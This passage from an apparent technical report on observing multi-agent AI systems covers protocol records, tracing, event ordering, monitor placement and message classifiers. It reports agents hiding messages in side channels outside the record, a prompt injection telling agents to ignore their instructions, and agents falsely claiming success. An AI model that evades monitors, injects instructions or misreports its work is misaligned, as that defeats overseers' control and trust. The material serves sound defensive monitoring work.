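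The orchestrator also has to state the A2A version with every request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a missing version means 0.3, not the latest. An observer that watches both old and new agents needs to know the version because it affects how agents report that a task is finished. Predoaia and colleagues' agents marked their last update on a task with a field called "final". Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains that version 1.0 drops this field, so an observer that still waited for it would treat every task finished under that version as unfinished.

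Next the orchestrator sends its request as an A2A message. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists the fields of such a message, which include an identifier, the sender's role and one or more parts that hold text, files or data. Because this job will take a while, A creates a task and returns it at once instead of replying directly. The task has its own identifier, 4183, and a context identifier, C-9, which groups related tasks and messages.

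A now calls an editing tool through MCP. The request names the tool and gives the file and the new text as arguments. If the server requires confirmation first, it returns a result marked "input required", and A's client repeats the original call with the answer. The observer then sees two requests for one edit and should count them as one. MCP allows servers to request input only while they are handling a client's request, so the observer can trace every such prompt to the client request that caused it.

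MCP does not require A to mention task 4183 in this call, so the observer may have an A2A record of the task and an MCP record of the tool call with nothing to link them.

When the edit succeeds, A returns an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and marks the task as completed. A task that has ended cannot restart, according to the A2A documentation page *life of a task*. If the orchestrator wants a correction, it starts a new task in context C-9 and can refer to task 4183.

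In the A2A records, the date-format loop would look like two sets of tasks, each running smoothly to completion. B's reversals belong to a different task in a different context, and B's messages need not mention 4183. The connection is visible only in the tool calls, which keep changing the same function in the same file, and in the repository's history.

### What the protocols leave out

Predoaia and colleagues compared A2A and MCP by building the same small team of agents with each protocol. A coordinating agent asked a second agent to write a software model from a description. A third checked the grammar, a fourth compared the model with the description, and any errors went back for another attempt. The A2A version took 1,898 lines of code and six steps for each hand-over between agents, while the MCP version took 1,255 lines and two steps. But A2A kept the same task and context identifiers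 throughout, so the researchers could reconstruct the complete interaction. With MCP, developers have to write the code to track these identifiers themselves.

Neither protocol offered an identifier for the whole job, above the level of individual tasks, and both teams needed an outside tool, Langfuse, to trace their work. This was one simple workflow with a fixed order of steps, so it is weak evidence about large groups. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) implementation, the coordinating agent reported each agent's inputs and outputs through MCP's logging feature, which the July version of the protocol has since deprecated. The feature will keep working for at least a year, but a new observer shouldn't rely on it. For structured records, MCP recommends OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting them.

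Kang and Diponegoro looked for broader omissions by checking five protocols against six requirements for a group of agents that makes decisions together. The protocols were MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The requirements were control of membership, structured debate, voting, preservation of minority views, escalation to a human, and an audit log from which someone could replay the decision. No protocol scored more than 2 out of 12 points, and none fully met any requirement.

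The totals make the protocols look worse for an observer than they are. Twenty coding agents don't need a standard way to vote, and Kang and Diponegoro deliberately judge what the specifications contain, not what developers can build on top of them. Two of the gaps do matter. The first is that no protocol defines when and how to refer a decision to someone with authority. MCP's requests for user input during a tool call don't count, because they collect input for the tool. The second is that no protocol defines a tamper-evident log designed for decisions. A2A's optional Traceability extension adds identifiers that link related events, but it doesn't protect the record against later changes.

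Their assessment of MCP needs updating. They gave it partial credit for audit, in part because its sessions preserved connection state, but the July version removed sessions. That version also standardised the fields that carry trace identifiers, which are more useful to an observer than sessions were.

Anyone can define an extension to A2A, but Kang and Diponegoro found in June 2026 that nobody had proposed one for governance. They sketch some of the missing messages, including one that refers a decision to a named person when the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. Zou and colleagues propose a separate trust layer beneath the existing protocols. Each agent would have an identity card tying it to its developer, code, operator and place of deployment, and would sign a record of every action with a key protected by the operating system. They leave performance tests to later work. *A2A-CaseVerify*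 (2026) offers linked evidence for tasks that cross company boundaries, where each side's log may hold only half of the exchange.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) gives one of the few measurements of how much better records help an observer. It compares a view built from A2A's own events, such as messages, task status changes and final results, with a view that adds the plan, the reasons for choosing each agent, the route the work took and each agent's intermediate output. Recall of incidents rose from 0.85 to 1.00, and in the healthcare cases from 0.33 to 1.00. The perfect score is probably inflated, since the same researchers chose both the test cases and the extra fields. It is still easy to believe that the extra fields help, because an observer can't notice that work has gone to the wrong agent without knowing which agent was supposed to get it.

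### A usable event record

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a standard log entry for every A2A interaction that records the calling agent, the agent it called, the task, the parent task, the permissions used, the time and the outcome. The entry has no field for the message's content, what a tool changed or evidence that nobody has altered the log. A fuller record needs eight fields. The last column of the table shows how an observer might fill them in for A's edit.

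| Field | Question it answers | Best source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent acted? | The credential it logged in with, not the name it gives | Agent A, credential 17 |
| Principal | On whose authority? | The authorisation passed down from the first request | Head of billing |
| Parent task | Which larger job does this belong to? | A2A task and context identifiers | Task 4183, context C-9 |
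| Causal predecessor | Which earlier event led to this one? | The parent identifier in the trace | Orchestrator's message 88 |
| Content | What did the agent say or request? | Message parts and tool arguments | "Write dates as day-month-year" |
| Tool effect | What actually changed? | The repository or database | Fingerprint of the function before and after |
| Time | When did it happen? | The recording machine's clock, with an event number | 14:02:07, event 311 |
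| Integrity check | Has anyone altered the record? | A fingerprint of this entry and the one before | Matches event 310 |

The tool effect should come from the system that changed, because an agent can report a failed edit as successful or describe an edit wrongly. The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from data and that changes if the data changes. After B restores the old date format, the function's hash returns to its value before A's edit, so the observer can catch the loop by comparing a few hashes, without asking a language model to interpret forty explanations.

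Hashes also help detect changes to the log. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, changing event 310 means its hash no longer matches the one stored in event 311. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the operator should regularly copy the newest one to a system the agents can't reach. The hashes can't reveal that an event was never recorded or that an entry was false when it was written.

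*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a trace that stores an agent's claim to have finished separately from the evidence for that claim, the result of checking it and the decision to accept it. With this record, the observer could spot an agent that built on another agent's work before it had been checked.

Records this detailed can expose private data. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends supporting redaction, limits on how long records are kept, or storage of only a summary of where information came from. Each makes the observer's job harder. For example, if the operator deletes message texts after a day, the observer can't check whether an agent changed its answer without new evidence last week.

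### How tracing fills in the record

Much of the record can come from tracing, a technique for following a request through many separate services. In the World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard, each request carries a field called "traceparent", which contains one identifier for the whole trace and another for the operation that sent the request. Each recorded operation is called a span.

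In the invoice example, the orchestrator starts trace T, records its request to agent A as span 1, and sends both identifiers to A. Agent A records its own work as span 2, with span 1 as its parent, and passes on T and 2 when it calls the editing tool. The tool's server records span 3, with span 2 as its parent. The observer can assemble the three programs' records into a tree that runs from the orchestrator's request to the edited file. The shared trace identifier joins the A2A task to its MCP tool call.

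MCP's July version standardized the names of the fields that carry this information. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* advises agents to pass it in the headers of their web requests, but doesn't require them to. If one program in the chain drops the field, the tree splits and one job looks to the observer like two unrelated ones.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add a common vocabulary for model calls, agents' work and tool use, according to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Agents built with different software can then record a tool call in the same way, so the observer needs only one program to read their records. Spans also give the time and duration of each operation, but they don't establish who authorised it or protect the record from changes. The paper also argues that an agent's reasons can't in general be reconstructed faithfully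 from its saved states, so if they are needed, the system has to record them as the agent acts.

A more basic limit of tracing is that it can miss collective failures. A trace follows work as one program hands it to the next, but A and B in the date-format loop never hand each other anything. Their edits therefore appear in separate traces, each of which looks normal. OpenTelemetry can link traces, but a program must first detect that they are related. At the invented company, it would do so by grouping tool effects by file.

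Operators of large websites often keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to measure typical delays. An observer looking for a few bad events among 10,000 daily messages should receive every message.

### Putting events in order

Before concluding that one agent's action caused another's, the observer has to know which came first. Log timestamps are unreliable for this when the agents run on different machines, because the clocks may differ by more than the interval between messages.

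Suppose that agent B's clock is four seconds slow. At 12:00:05, A tells B that it has changed the date format. At 12:00:06, A tells the orchestrator that its task is finished. At 12:00:07, B tells the orchestrator that its tests now fail, but B's clock shows 12:00:03. A log sorted by time puts B's message first. A reader would conclude that the tests had failed before A's change, and that A had reported success three seconds after B reported the failure.

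In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without physical clocks. One event happens before another if both occur in the same process and it comes first, if it is the sending of a message and the other is the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such steps leads from it to the other. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, which means that neither could have influenced the other through the messages.

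Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, capture this relation exactly. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the group. When it sends a message, it adds one to its own counter and attaches the list. When it receives a message, it keeps the larger number in each position of the attached list and its own, then adds one to its own counter.

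| Message | Time on sender's clock | True time | Counters for A, B, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tells B of the change | 12:00:05 | 12:00:05 | (1, 0, 0) |
| A reports its task finished | 12:00:06 | 12:00:06 | (2, 0, 0) |
| B reports failing tests | 12:00:03 | 12:00:07 | (1, 2, 0) |

B's list starts at (0, 0, 0). When A's message arrives, B copies the 1 from A's position and adds one to its own position for the receipt, which gives (1, 1, 0). B adds another one when it sends its complaint, which gives (1, 2, 0).

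One event happened before another if none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. A's change, at (1, 0, 0), therefore came before B's complaint, at (1, 2, 0), whatever the clocks showed. A's report, at (2, 0, 0), was concurrent with B's complaint, because each list has a counter larger than the other's. The messages contain no evidence that A knew of the failing tests when it reported success, so the observer has no grounds to accuse A of hiding them.

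Lamport's original method used a single counter for each agent. It never puts an effect before its cause, but it would number A's report 2 and B's complaint 3 even though their order didn't matter. Vector clocks avoid this, but with twenty agents every message has to carry twenty numbers, and the list has to change when agents join or leave.

A vector clock also shows only that influence was possible, since B may have received A's message and ignored it. The clock can miss influence too. If A changes a file without announcing it and B later reads that file, no message connects the two agents, so their actions look independent in the counters. An observer can record this link by treating the repository as another member of the group, with its own counter, so that each edit counts as a message to the repository and each read as a message from it.

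Neither MCP nor A2A provides any of this, although developers could put the counters in A2A's message field for extra data. If a company's agents all communicate through one gateway, a simpler option is to have the gateway number messages as they pass. An agent can't answer a message before the gateway delivers it, so an answer always gets a higher number than its question. As with Lamport's single counter, an observer can't tell from these numbers that two messages were independent.

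### A consistent picture of the whole group

Some checks need the state of all agents at once, and asking the agents one after another can produce a combined state that was never possible. Suppose only the agent holding a lock may edit the date function, and A passes the lock to B in a message. An observer that asks A just before it sends the lock, and B just after the lock arrives, will find two holders. If it asks A just after it sends the lock, and B just before the lock arrives, it will find none.

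A consistent snapshot avoids both errors. It contains one recorded state for each agent and the messages still in transit, and it never includes the receipt of a message without its sending. The picture with two holders breaks this rule because it shows B having received a lock that A has not yet sent. The picture with no holder becomes correct once the observer adds the lock in transit.

Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) describes a method for taking such snapshots without stopping the system. One agent records its own state and sends a marker to every agent it can message, before sending them anything else. An agent that receives a marker for the first time records its state immediately and sends markers in the same way. It then records the messages that arrive from each of the other agents until that agent's marker arrives, because those messages were in transit.

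The resulting snapshot shows a state the group could have passed through, though it may not match the group's actual state at any single moment. That is enough to detect conditions that last once they begin, such as the circular wait that Klein and Dellarocas described. If a snapshot shows five agents in a circle, each waiting for the next, they are still waiting when the observer reads it, whereas a temporary overload might already be over.

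The method assumes that messages between any two agents arrive in the order they were sent and that none are lost. Separate web requests can arrive out of order, so developers would have to number them. The software around the language model should record the state and send the markers, because the model might omit a marker or describe its own state incorrectly.

### Messages from the observer to the agents

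To act, an observer needs a way to reach the agents, and the protocols limit which actions it can choose. The five basic commands are to cancel a task, pause it, resume it, isolate an agent from the others, and acknowledge that a command has taken effect. A2A and MCP support these commands unevenly.

| Command | A2A | MCP | What the operator may have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Yes, and for good | Yes, by closing the connection or, for long tasks, by a cancel message | A check for changes already made |
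| Pause | Only when the agent itself stops to ask for input or authorisation | Only when the server needs input | A gateway that holds back the agent's next request |
| Resume | By sending the requested input | By repeating the call with the requested input | A check that files haven't changed in the meantime |
| Isolate | No | No | Withdrawal of credentials and a network block |
| Acknowledge | The reply to a cancel request contains the task | A reply may confirm only that the message arrived | Evidence from tool and network logs that work has stopped |

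The lack of a pause command is awkward because an observer is often unsure whether an action is harmful. If it cancels A's task to investigate a suspicious edit and the edit turns out to be harmless, A can't resume the task, so the orchestrator has to start a new one and give A the background again. A gateway that holds A's requests for a few minutes has much the same effect as a pause, provided A's software doesn't treat the delay as a failure and retry.

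An observer also can't be certain that cancelling a task will stop the agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a command that cancels a task in progress and requires special authorisation, so the observer needs its own credentials. In an earlier version, Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, cancelling a task ends updates about it only "if supported". Even if the updates end, the agent may still be working.

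Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies that a client using MCP over HTTP cancels an ordinary request by closing its response stream. A network fault can also break that stream, in which case the client must resend the request with a new ID. A cancellation and a dropped connection may look the same to the server. The observer should therefore log its own cancellations and check the file before concluding that an edit never happened or that two requests made two edits.

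For longer jobs, an MCP server can return a task handle, which the client uses to check on the job or cancel it. The July version removed the command that listed all tasks, because a server without sessions can't safely determine which tasks a client should see. An observer can therefore stop all tasks at once only if it collected their handles as the tasks began.

ANP's top layer handles task execution, so whether an observer can cancel a task depends on the standard the agents have agreed to use. An operator who needs dependable control over all agents should build it into the gateway and the access system, and use the protocols' own commands as a less forceful first attempt.

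### Traffic outside the protocols

All these records depend on agents using the channels that the operator provides. An agent can also leave a note for another in a code comment, a shared document or a file name, which creates no A2A message. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents communicated through a secret message board. Private channels like these are harder to notice than encryption or missing trace fields because they leave no visible gap in the official record.

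*Agent-Native Applications* includes data from the machines in its audit trail, alongside the records of agents, models and tools. For the invented company, this would add network logs and storage logs. Network logs show which address a machine contacted, when it did so and how much data it sent. Storage logs show which account wrote a file and which accounts later read it. If B always opens the same obscure file shortly after A changes it, the storage log shows a possible channel between them, even though neither agent has sent a message.

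These logs lack the task, the principal and usually the content, so the observer has to match them to the protocol records by machine, account and time. Matching works best when each agent has its own account. If all twenty share one, the log shows only that some agent opened the file. With separate accounts, the observer can look for a tool call or message that matches each connection and each access to a shared file, and investigate the unmatched ones first. Some of these will be harmless, such as automatic software updates, and the operator can add them to a list of expected traffic.

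## Where to place the observer and how it reads messages

An observer can stop a message only if the message must pass through it to reach the recipient. An observer that only receives a copy can read the same content but can act only after delivery. The observer's position also determines how many agents it can compare, how much it slows them down and what happens when it fails.

### Four placements

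The Sentinel Agents paper (Gosmar and Dahl, November 2026 version) describes four ways to place the observer: beside one agent, as a gateway, as a listener to all traffic, or as a hybrid of these.

A sidecar is an observer that runs on the same machine as the one agent it monitors. It intercepts everything the agent sends and receives, so it can block a message or remove personal data before delivery. Checking messages locally keeps the delay short. However, a sidecar monitors only its own agent's traffic. At the invented company, a sidecar beside agent A would detect that the old date format kept coming back, but not that B was restoring it. Each agent also needs its own sidecar, so a system with twenty agents needs twenty of them.

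A sidecar can miss messages if its agent has another way to send them. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends network rules that force all traffic through the sidecar. A wrapper inside the agent's own software is easier to install, but it isn't guaranteed to capture every call. If every call has to go through the observer, an empty log means that the agent made no calls. Otherwise, the agent may have made calls that bypassed the observer.

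A gateway is a service that all messages must pass through. It can inspect all traffic between agents, block any message before delivery and apply the same policy to every agent. *guardscope* (2026) lists eleven gateways that accept added policy checks, so few companies would need to write their own. But an overloaded gateway slows every agent. If the gateway crashes, either all the agents stop or their messages go through unchecked, and the operator must choose which in advance.

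A gateway also misses what happens inside an agent. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a gateway can't enforce policies on an agent's reasoning, what it reads from its memory, or its actions inside a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent runs code. If agent A edits and tests a file in its sandbox, nothing reaches the gateway until A sends the result out. AgentSight, a tool that *guardscope* describes, fills part of this gap by matching an agent's model traffic with events in the operating system.

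A continuous listener subscribes to a copy of all the traffic. It has the widest view of the group and adds no delay, but it can't block anything. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* describes an example from a telephone support line. A second model reads the caller's words in the background and, if it finds a problem, adds an instruction to the support agent's context. The agent sees the instruction only on its next turn. If another agent has taken over the call by then, the instruction goes to that agent. This delay is acceptable if an agent changes a date format, which someone can change back, but not if it deletes a customer database.

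When a listener crashes, the agents carry on as before, so nobody may notice unless the listener sends status reports like those in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*. The listener in Gosmar and Dahl's prototype stores queued messages only in memory, so a crash would lose them. They suggest a durable message queue for real use.

A hybrid design combines a gateway where messages enter and leave the group, sidecars beside particular agents, and a listener for the whole group. It can block some messages and still detect patterns across agents. The delay it adds depends on which checks run before delivery. It also has more parts that can fail, and their policies can become inconsistent if the operator updates one and forgets another.

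The extra stop on a message's route adds very little delay. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (Zettl and Gosmar, 2026) timed a team of three agents on 135 programming tasks. The messaging protocol added 7.2 milliseconds per handover, or 0.11% of the running time, and the language models took up nearly all the rest. A gateway's delay should therefore depend mostly on how it reads each message.

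According to *AgentSoV* (2026), no benchmark yet compares monitor placements in multi-agent systems on a fixed budget. The case for each placement therefore rests on engineering arguments like these. *AgentSoV* also cites tests in which the way a monitor collected its observations could matter more than the strength of its model.

### Who detects and who decides

In Gosmar and Dahl's architecture, Sentinels detect trouble and a separate Coordinator decides how to respond. The Coordinator sets the rules and thresholds and distributes them to the Sentinels. They send back alerts in a standard format, and the Coordinator can then change a policy, withdraw an agent's access or quarantine the agent.

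One reason for the split is that a single Coordinator can weigh alerts from several Sentinels and treat all agents alike. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. They argue that a model asked to both judge a run and give advice has an incentive to find a problem, and may derail an agent that was doing well.

The split also adds delay. In a log from Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, three agents were planning a trip when the vendor agent told the others to ignore their instructions and book a non-refundable flight. The Sentinel's alert came about ten seconds later, and the Coordinator announced the vendor's quarantine about four seconds after that. By then, the vendor had posted two more messages, one with contact details for payment. The quarantine works only if the software that relays messages, or the agents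 themselves, check the list of quarantined senders.

### Ways to judge a message

A fixed rule searches messages for a pattern, such as the name of a file that holds passwords. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. But it misses a harmful request that is worded differently, and it flags harmless messages that quote the pattern, such as security reports.

Behavioural counts measure how an agent sends messages, not what the messages mean. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype raises a signal when an agent sends more than eight messages in ten seconds, when it reuses a distinctive four-word phrase from at least two of its earlier messages, or when a message is far longer than its usual ones.

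A language model can interpret what a message asks for, whatever its wording. In the prototype, the model scores each message from 0 to 1 for five kinds of attack, including prompt injection, which means planting instructions to divert another agent. The Sentinel flags a message if its prompt injection score is at least 0.70 or any other score is at least 0.50.

Fact-checking compares a claim with an outside source. In Gosmar and Dahl's example, an agent claims the Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall, and the Sentinel could check this in a reference work. In a team of coding agents, the most useful sources are the company's own records. If agent A reports that all tests pass, the observer can check the test log.

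### The Sentinel evaluation

Gosmar and Dahl tested the first three methods on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The 500 attacks were 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 false or unsupported claims, 50 misuses of tools and 50 cases of false identity. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately difficult to classify, such as authorised data exports and quotations of attacks. Grok 4.7 wrote all the messages, so neither of the tested models had to judge its own text. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages as attack or harmless, and each agreed with at least 98 of the intended labels.

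The two readers were small models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, running on a single laptop. The table shows how well they performed alone and in two combinations with other methods. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Method | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 130 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
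| Gemma alone | 419 | 57 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, rules or counts | 419 | 84 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Gemma in a cascade | 419 | 57 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Qwen alone | 217 | 11 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, rules or counts | 276 | 58 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Qwen in a cascade | 232 | 23 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The four rules caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 harder ones. This result exaggerates the rules' weakness, because an attack's difficulty largely depended on whether it contained the patterns they match. Gemma caught every attempt to extract data but only 68 of the 100 false claims, which it had to judge from its own knowledge. Gosmar and Dahl did not test fact-checking against outside sources.

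Flagging a message whenever any method flags it made results worse with Gemma, because the rules found no attack that Gemma had missed and added 27 false alarms. With Qwen, the rules and counts found 59 more attacks and added 47 false alarms. Flagging a message only when both the rules and the model flag it was worse still, because it discarded every attack that the rules had missed.

Much of the difference between the models came from how they used the scoring scale. Qwen scored many attacks just below the thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the conversations to choose better thresholds and tested them on the other half. For Qwen, they cut each threshold to 60% of its original value, so the one for prompt injection fell from 0.70 to 0.42. Recall rose from 0.40 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.56 to 0.80, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. Gemma's F1 rose only from 0.88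 to 0.89. An operator who compares models at the same fixed thresholds may therefore reject one that would perform well with adjusted thresholds.

The observer often detected an attack without identifying its type. Gemma flagged 44 of the 50 cases of false identity but put only 8 in the right category. A Coordinator that used these categories to decide whether to withdraw credentials or quarantine the sender would often choose the wrong response.

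Rules and counts took well under a millisecond per message, while Gemma took 9.5 seconds on average and Qwen 5.6. At Gemma's speed, one laptop would need about 26 hours to read the invented company's 10,000 daily messages, only slightly less than the 28 hours a person would need. Commercial models on remote servers are faster, averaging about one to three seconds per call as judges in *MCAIR* (2026). Even so, if every message had to wait until the model had read it, a chain of thirty messages would take up to a minute and a half longer.

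The evaluation did not test collusion or any other form of system-level detection. Almost all the conversations had only one message, so they rarely contained a pattern across messages. A separate test on 100 longer conversations covered rules and counts but not the language models. The counts detected 40 of the 50 hostile conversations and wrongly flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every one where someone had a good reason to repeat a question. Coding agents repeat themselves constantly, so the observer should treat such a count as a reason to read further.

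The results are good evidence that a small language model can recognise many suspicious messages that simple rules miss. They provide little evidence about the date-format loop, which contains no attack. Half of the test messages were attacks, so the precision figures would not hold at the company, where attacks are much rarer.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a costly reader

In a cascade, a fast reader handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a slower one. Suppose the fast reader gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The observer lets messages below 0.1 through, flags those above 0.9 and sends the rest to a language model. If 1,000 of the company's 10,000 daily messages go to Gemma, it takes under three hours to read them, instead of 26 hours for all 10,000.

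Gosmar and Dahl's cascade does only half of this. Their two most precise rules can flag a message without the model, and the model reads everything else. This removed the 27 extra false alarms but avoided only 89 of 1,000 model readings. It would avoid even fewer at the invented company, where few messages would match either rule. To avoid many readings, the reader that uses less compute must also be able to clear harmless messages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

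The first stage of a cascade may be confidently wrong. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that began with 847 security patterns on 108 runs in which a coding agent did something harmful and 108 matching harmless runs. A language model alone caught 95% of the harmful runs and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. The cascade caught 76% and flagged 44%, because the patterns settled many cases wrongly before they reached the model. Language models generated all the runs, which may have made them easier for another model to judge.

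A cascade also gains little if both judges make the same mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one that cut the cost of judging by 70% to 80% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. In another case, the cheap judge did little better than chance, so the cascade passed at least 92% of the items to the expensive one. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, some cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the second judge failed on the same items as the first.

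An observer can read messages cheaply with a small trained classifier instead of a list of patterns. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) trained one on word frequencies to spot agents that falsely claimed success. When each method could flag only 5% of the runs, the classifier caught 51% of the false claims and the best language-model judge caught 6%. The classifier took about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for the judge. A company with a few hundred labelled examples of its own failures might do well to try this before paying for a larger model.

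Nobody reads the messages that the first stage clears, so its misses go unnoticed. The operator should also send a random sample of cleared messages to the language model. If the model finds real failures in the sample, the lower threshold is too high.

### When to read

The amount an observer reads depends on how often it reads and how much it rereads each time. Each agent at the invented company sends an average of 500 messages a day, so an observer that reads each message once makes 500 readings per agent. If it instead rereads the whole day's record after every new message, it reads one message, then two, and so on up to 500, for a total of 125,250 readings per agent and about 2.5 million for all twenty agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this growth as quadratic, meaning that doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the reading. Reading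 less often or rereading only the most recent messages keeps the total down.

Reading every step gives the earliest warning. In the *StepShield* tests, the language model judged each action before the agent carried it out. Of the harmful runs it flagged, it flagged 89% within three steps of the first harmful action. The security patterns typically flagged harmless steps, on average five steps before the first harmful one.

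*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less an observer helps when it reads less often, using 300 tasks in which a coding agent had to fix a real software fault. On the 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, advice every three steps led to a fix in 24% of cases, compared with 14% for advice every fifteen steps. On the 145 tasks that it had solved alone, the interval made little difference. Frequent reading is therefore worthwhile mainly when an agent is in trouble, but the observer doesn't have that information in advance.

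An observer can use a signal that takes little compute to decide when to look. Liu and colleagues built LivePlan, which checks every step against fixed rules within milliseconds and calls a language model only when a rule fires. The rules detect problems in the structure of the work, such as when the agent repeats an action in a loop, skips testing or spends seven steps in a row on the same phase. This focus on structure may explain why the rules did better than the *StepShield* patterns, which matched pieces of text that also occur in harmless code.

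Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with an adviser that read the run every five steps. With three different models as the working agent, LivePlan fixed 34%, 28% and 58% of the faults, while the regular adviser fixed 29%, 26% and 55%. Across the three models, LivePlan failed on 11 tasks that the agents had solved without help, compared with 44 for the regular adviser. Some of these failures may be chance, since an agent doesn't work the same way twice, but the gap suggests that unnecessary advice does damage.

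Wang and colleagues got a different result when they tested LivePlan on another agent. It fixed 27% of the faults, while a reader that looked every five steps fixed 34%. On a second agent, LivePlan did slightly better than that reader. They point out that the first agent used only free-form commands, which are hard to match to rules, while the second used eleven clearly defined tools. In an earlier trial on the same 300 tasks, 35 of the 152 failures never triggered LivePlan's rules. In these cases the agent worked in an orderly way but repaired the wrong code, made a faulty repair or fixed only part of the problem.

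The paper's own system, Cadence, varies the interval between readings. It first reads at step 5. If the agent is doing reasonably well, it waits seven steps before the next reading, then nine, and so on up to twenty. If it finds a serious problem, it rejects the proposed step and returns to an interval of five. Cadence fixed 42% of the faults on the first agent, more than any rival system.

The adaptive schedule explains only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues kept the power to reject a step but read at a fixed interval of five, the agent still fixed 42%. The adaptive schedule matched that with 5.9 readings per task instead of 8.0. A fixed interval of seven used 5.1 readings, but the success rate fell to 33%. Adapting the interval therefore saved about a quarter of the readings without lowering the success rate, which is useful but less impressive than the headline comparison.

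All of these studies concern single coding agents, so none tested signals that compare agents, such as one agent undoing another's edit. They do support combining rules, which catch repetition at once, with occasional scheduled readings, which can catch orderly mistakes that no rule anticipates.

### Observers for the invented company

The company should use a hybrid in which a listener does most of the reading. The mistakes its agents usually make are reversible, so a warning after delivery is normally soon enough. The listener should receive the repository's history as well as every message.

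For most actions, the gateway should check only permissions and a few precise rules, such as a block on sending password files outside the company. These checks take less than a millisecond. Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer data, should also wait at the gateway until a language model has reviewed them. If the agents attempt ten such actions a day, a ten-second delay for each adds up to only 100 seconds a day.

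Only the agent that releases new versions to customers needs a sidecar. It holds the most dangerous credentials, and a local check would still work if the gateway failed. Sidecars for the other nineteen agents would add maintenance and still couldn't compare one agent with another.

The Coordinator should be a small separate program that can tell the gateway to hold an agent's requests. The orchestrator shouldn't do this job because it would be judging its own assignments.

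The listener can run its lightweight checks on every event and have a language model read each agent's latest twenty messages after every twenty the agent sends. That makes 500 readings a day, which take a little over four hours in total if each takes 30 seconds on a laptop. The interval can drop to five messages for an agent that has just triggered an alarm.

Agent A changes the date format, B restores it and A changes it again. Under this arrangement, the third edit triggers the lightweight check because it returns the function to an earlier version for the second time. The listener then gives the language model the three edits and the two tasks behind them, and the model only has to judge whether both tasks can succeed. If it decides that they can't, the Coordinator learns of the conflict before the remaining 37 of the 40 edits are made.

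## Detecting failures that no single agent shows, and tracing their cause

The observer catches the date-format loop because someone wrote a rule about functions that return to an earlier version. Many collective failures have no such rule, either because nobody foresaw them or because they consist of a gradual change in how the agents work together. Zhang notes that monitoring agents one at a time can also miss harm when several agents each do part of it. The observer therefore needs to track how the whole group behaves and compare that with its normal behaviour.

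### Turning traffic into a graph

In a traffic graph, each agent is a point, called a node, and each message is a line, called an edge, from its sender to its recipient. The observer usually combines all the messages one agent sends another within an hour into a single edge and records their number. Twenty agents have 380 possible edges, because each can write to nineteen others. The observer can build a new graph every hour and compare it with those from previous weeks.

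A new edge appears when one agent writes to another for the first time. This is often harmless, since the orchestrator may have just given the two a joint task. The observer should check new edges against the orchestrator's task assignments and look more closely at pairs with no task in common. A change in the message rate on an existing edge can also be a warning. If two agents that normally exchange five messages an hour exchange fifty, they may be in a dispute or stuck in a loop.

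The observer can also measure how evenly the orchestrator spreads the work by squaring each agent's share of the tasks and adding the squares. If twenty agents each get 5% of the tasks, the sum is 0.05. If one agent gets half the tasks and the other nineteen split the rest equally, it is 0.26. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equally busy agents that would produce the same concentration, which is 20 in the even case and about 4 in the uneven one. In this example, the drop means that one agent's mistakes could affect half the company's work.

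The observer can compare what the agents write with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the outputs grow more alike, the agents may be copying a mistake from each other, or they may all be working on the same feature.

A graph of messages alone would miss the date-format loop if agents A and B never wrote to each other. The observer can catch it by adding a node for each shared file, database or account and drawing an edge whenever an agent reads or changes it. A and B would then both have many edges to the date function. The observer can also use these edges to add up the group's use of a limited resource, which it needed to do in the fishery example.

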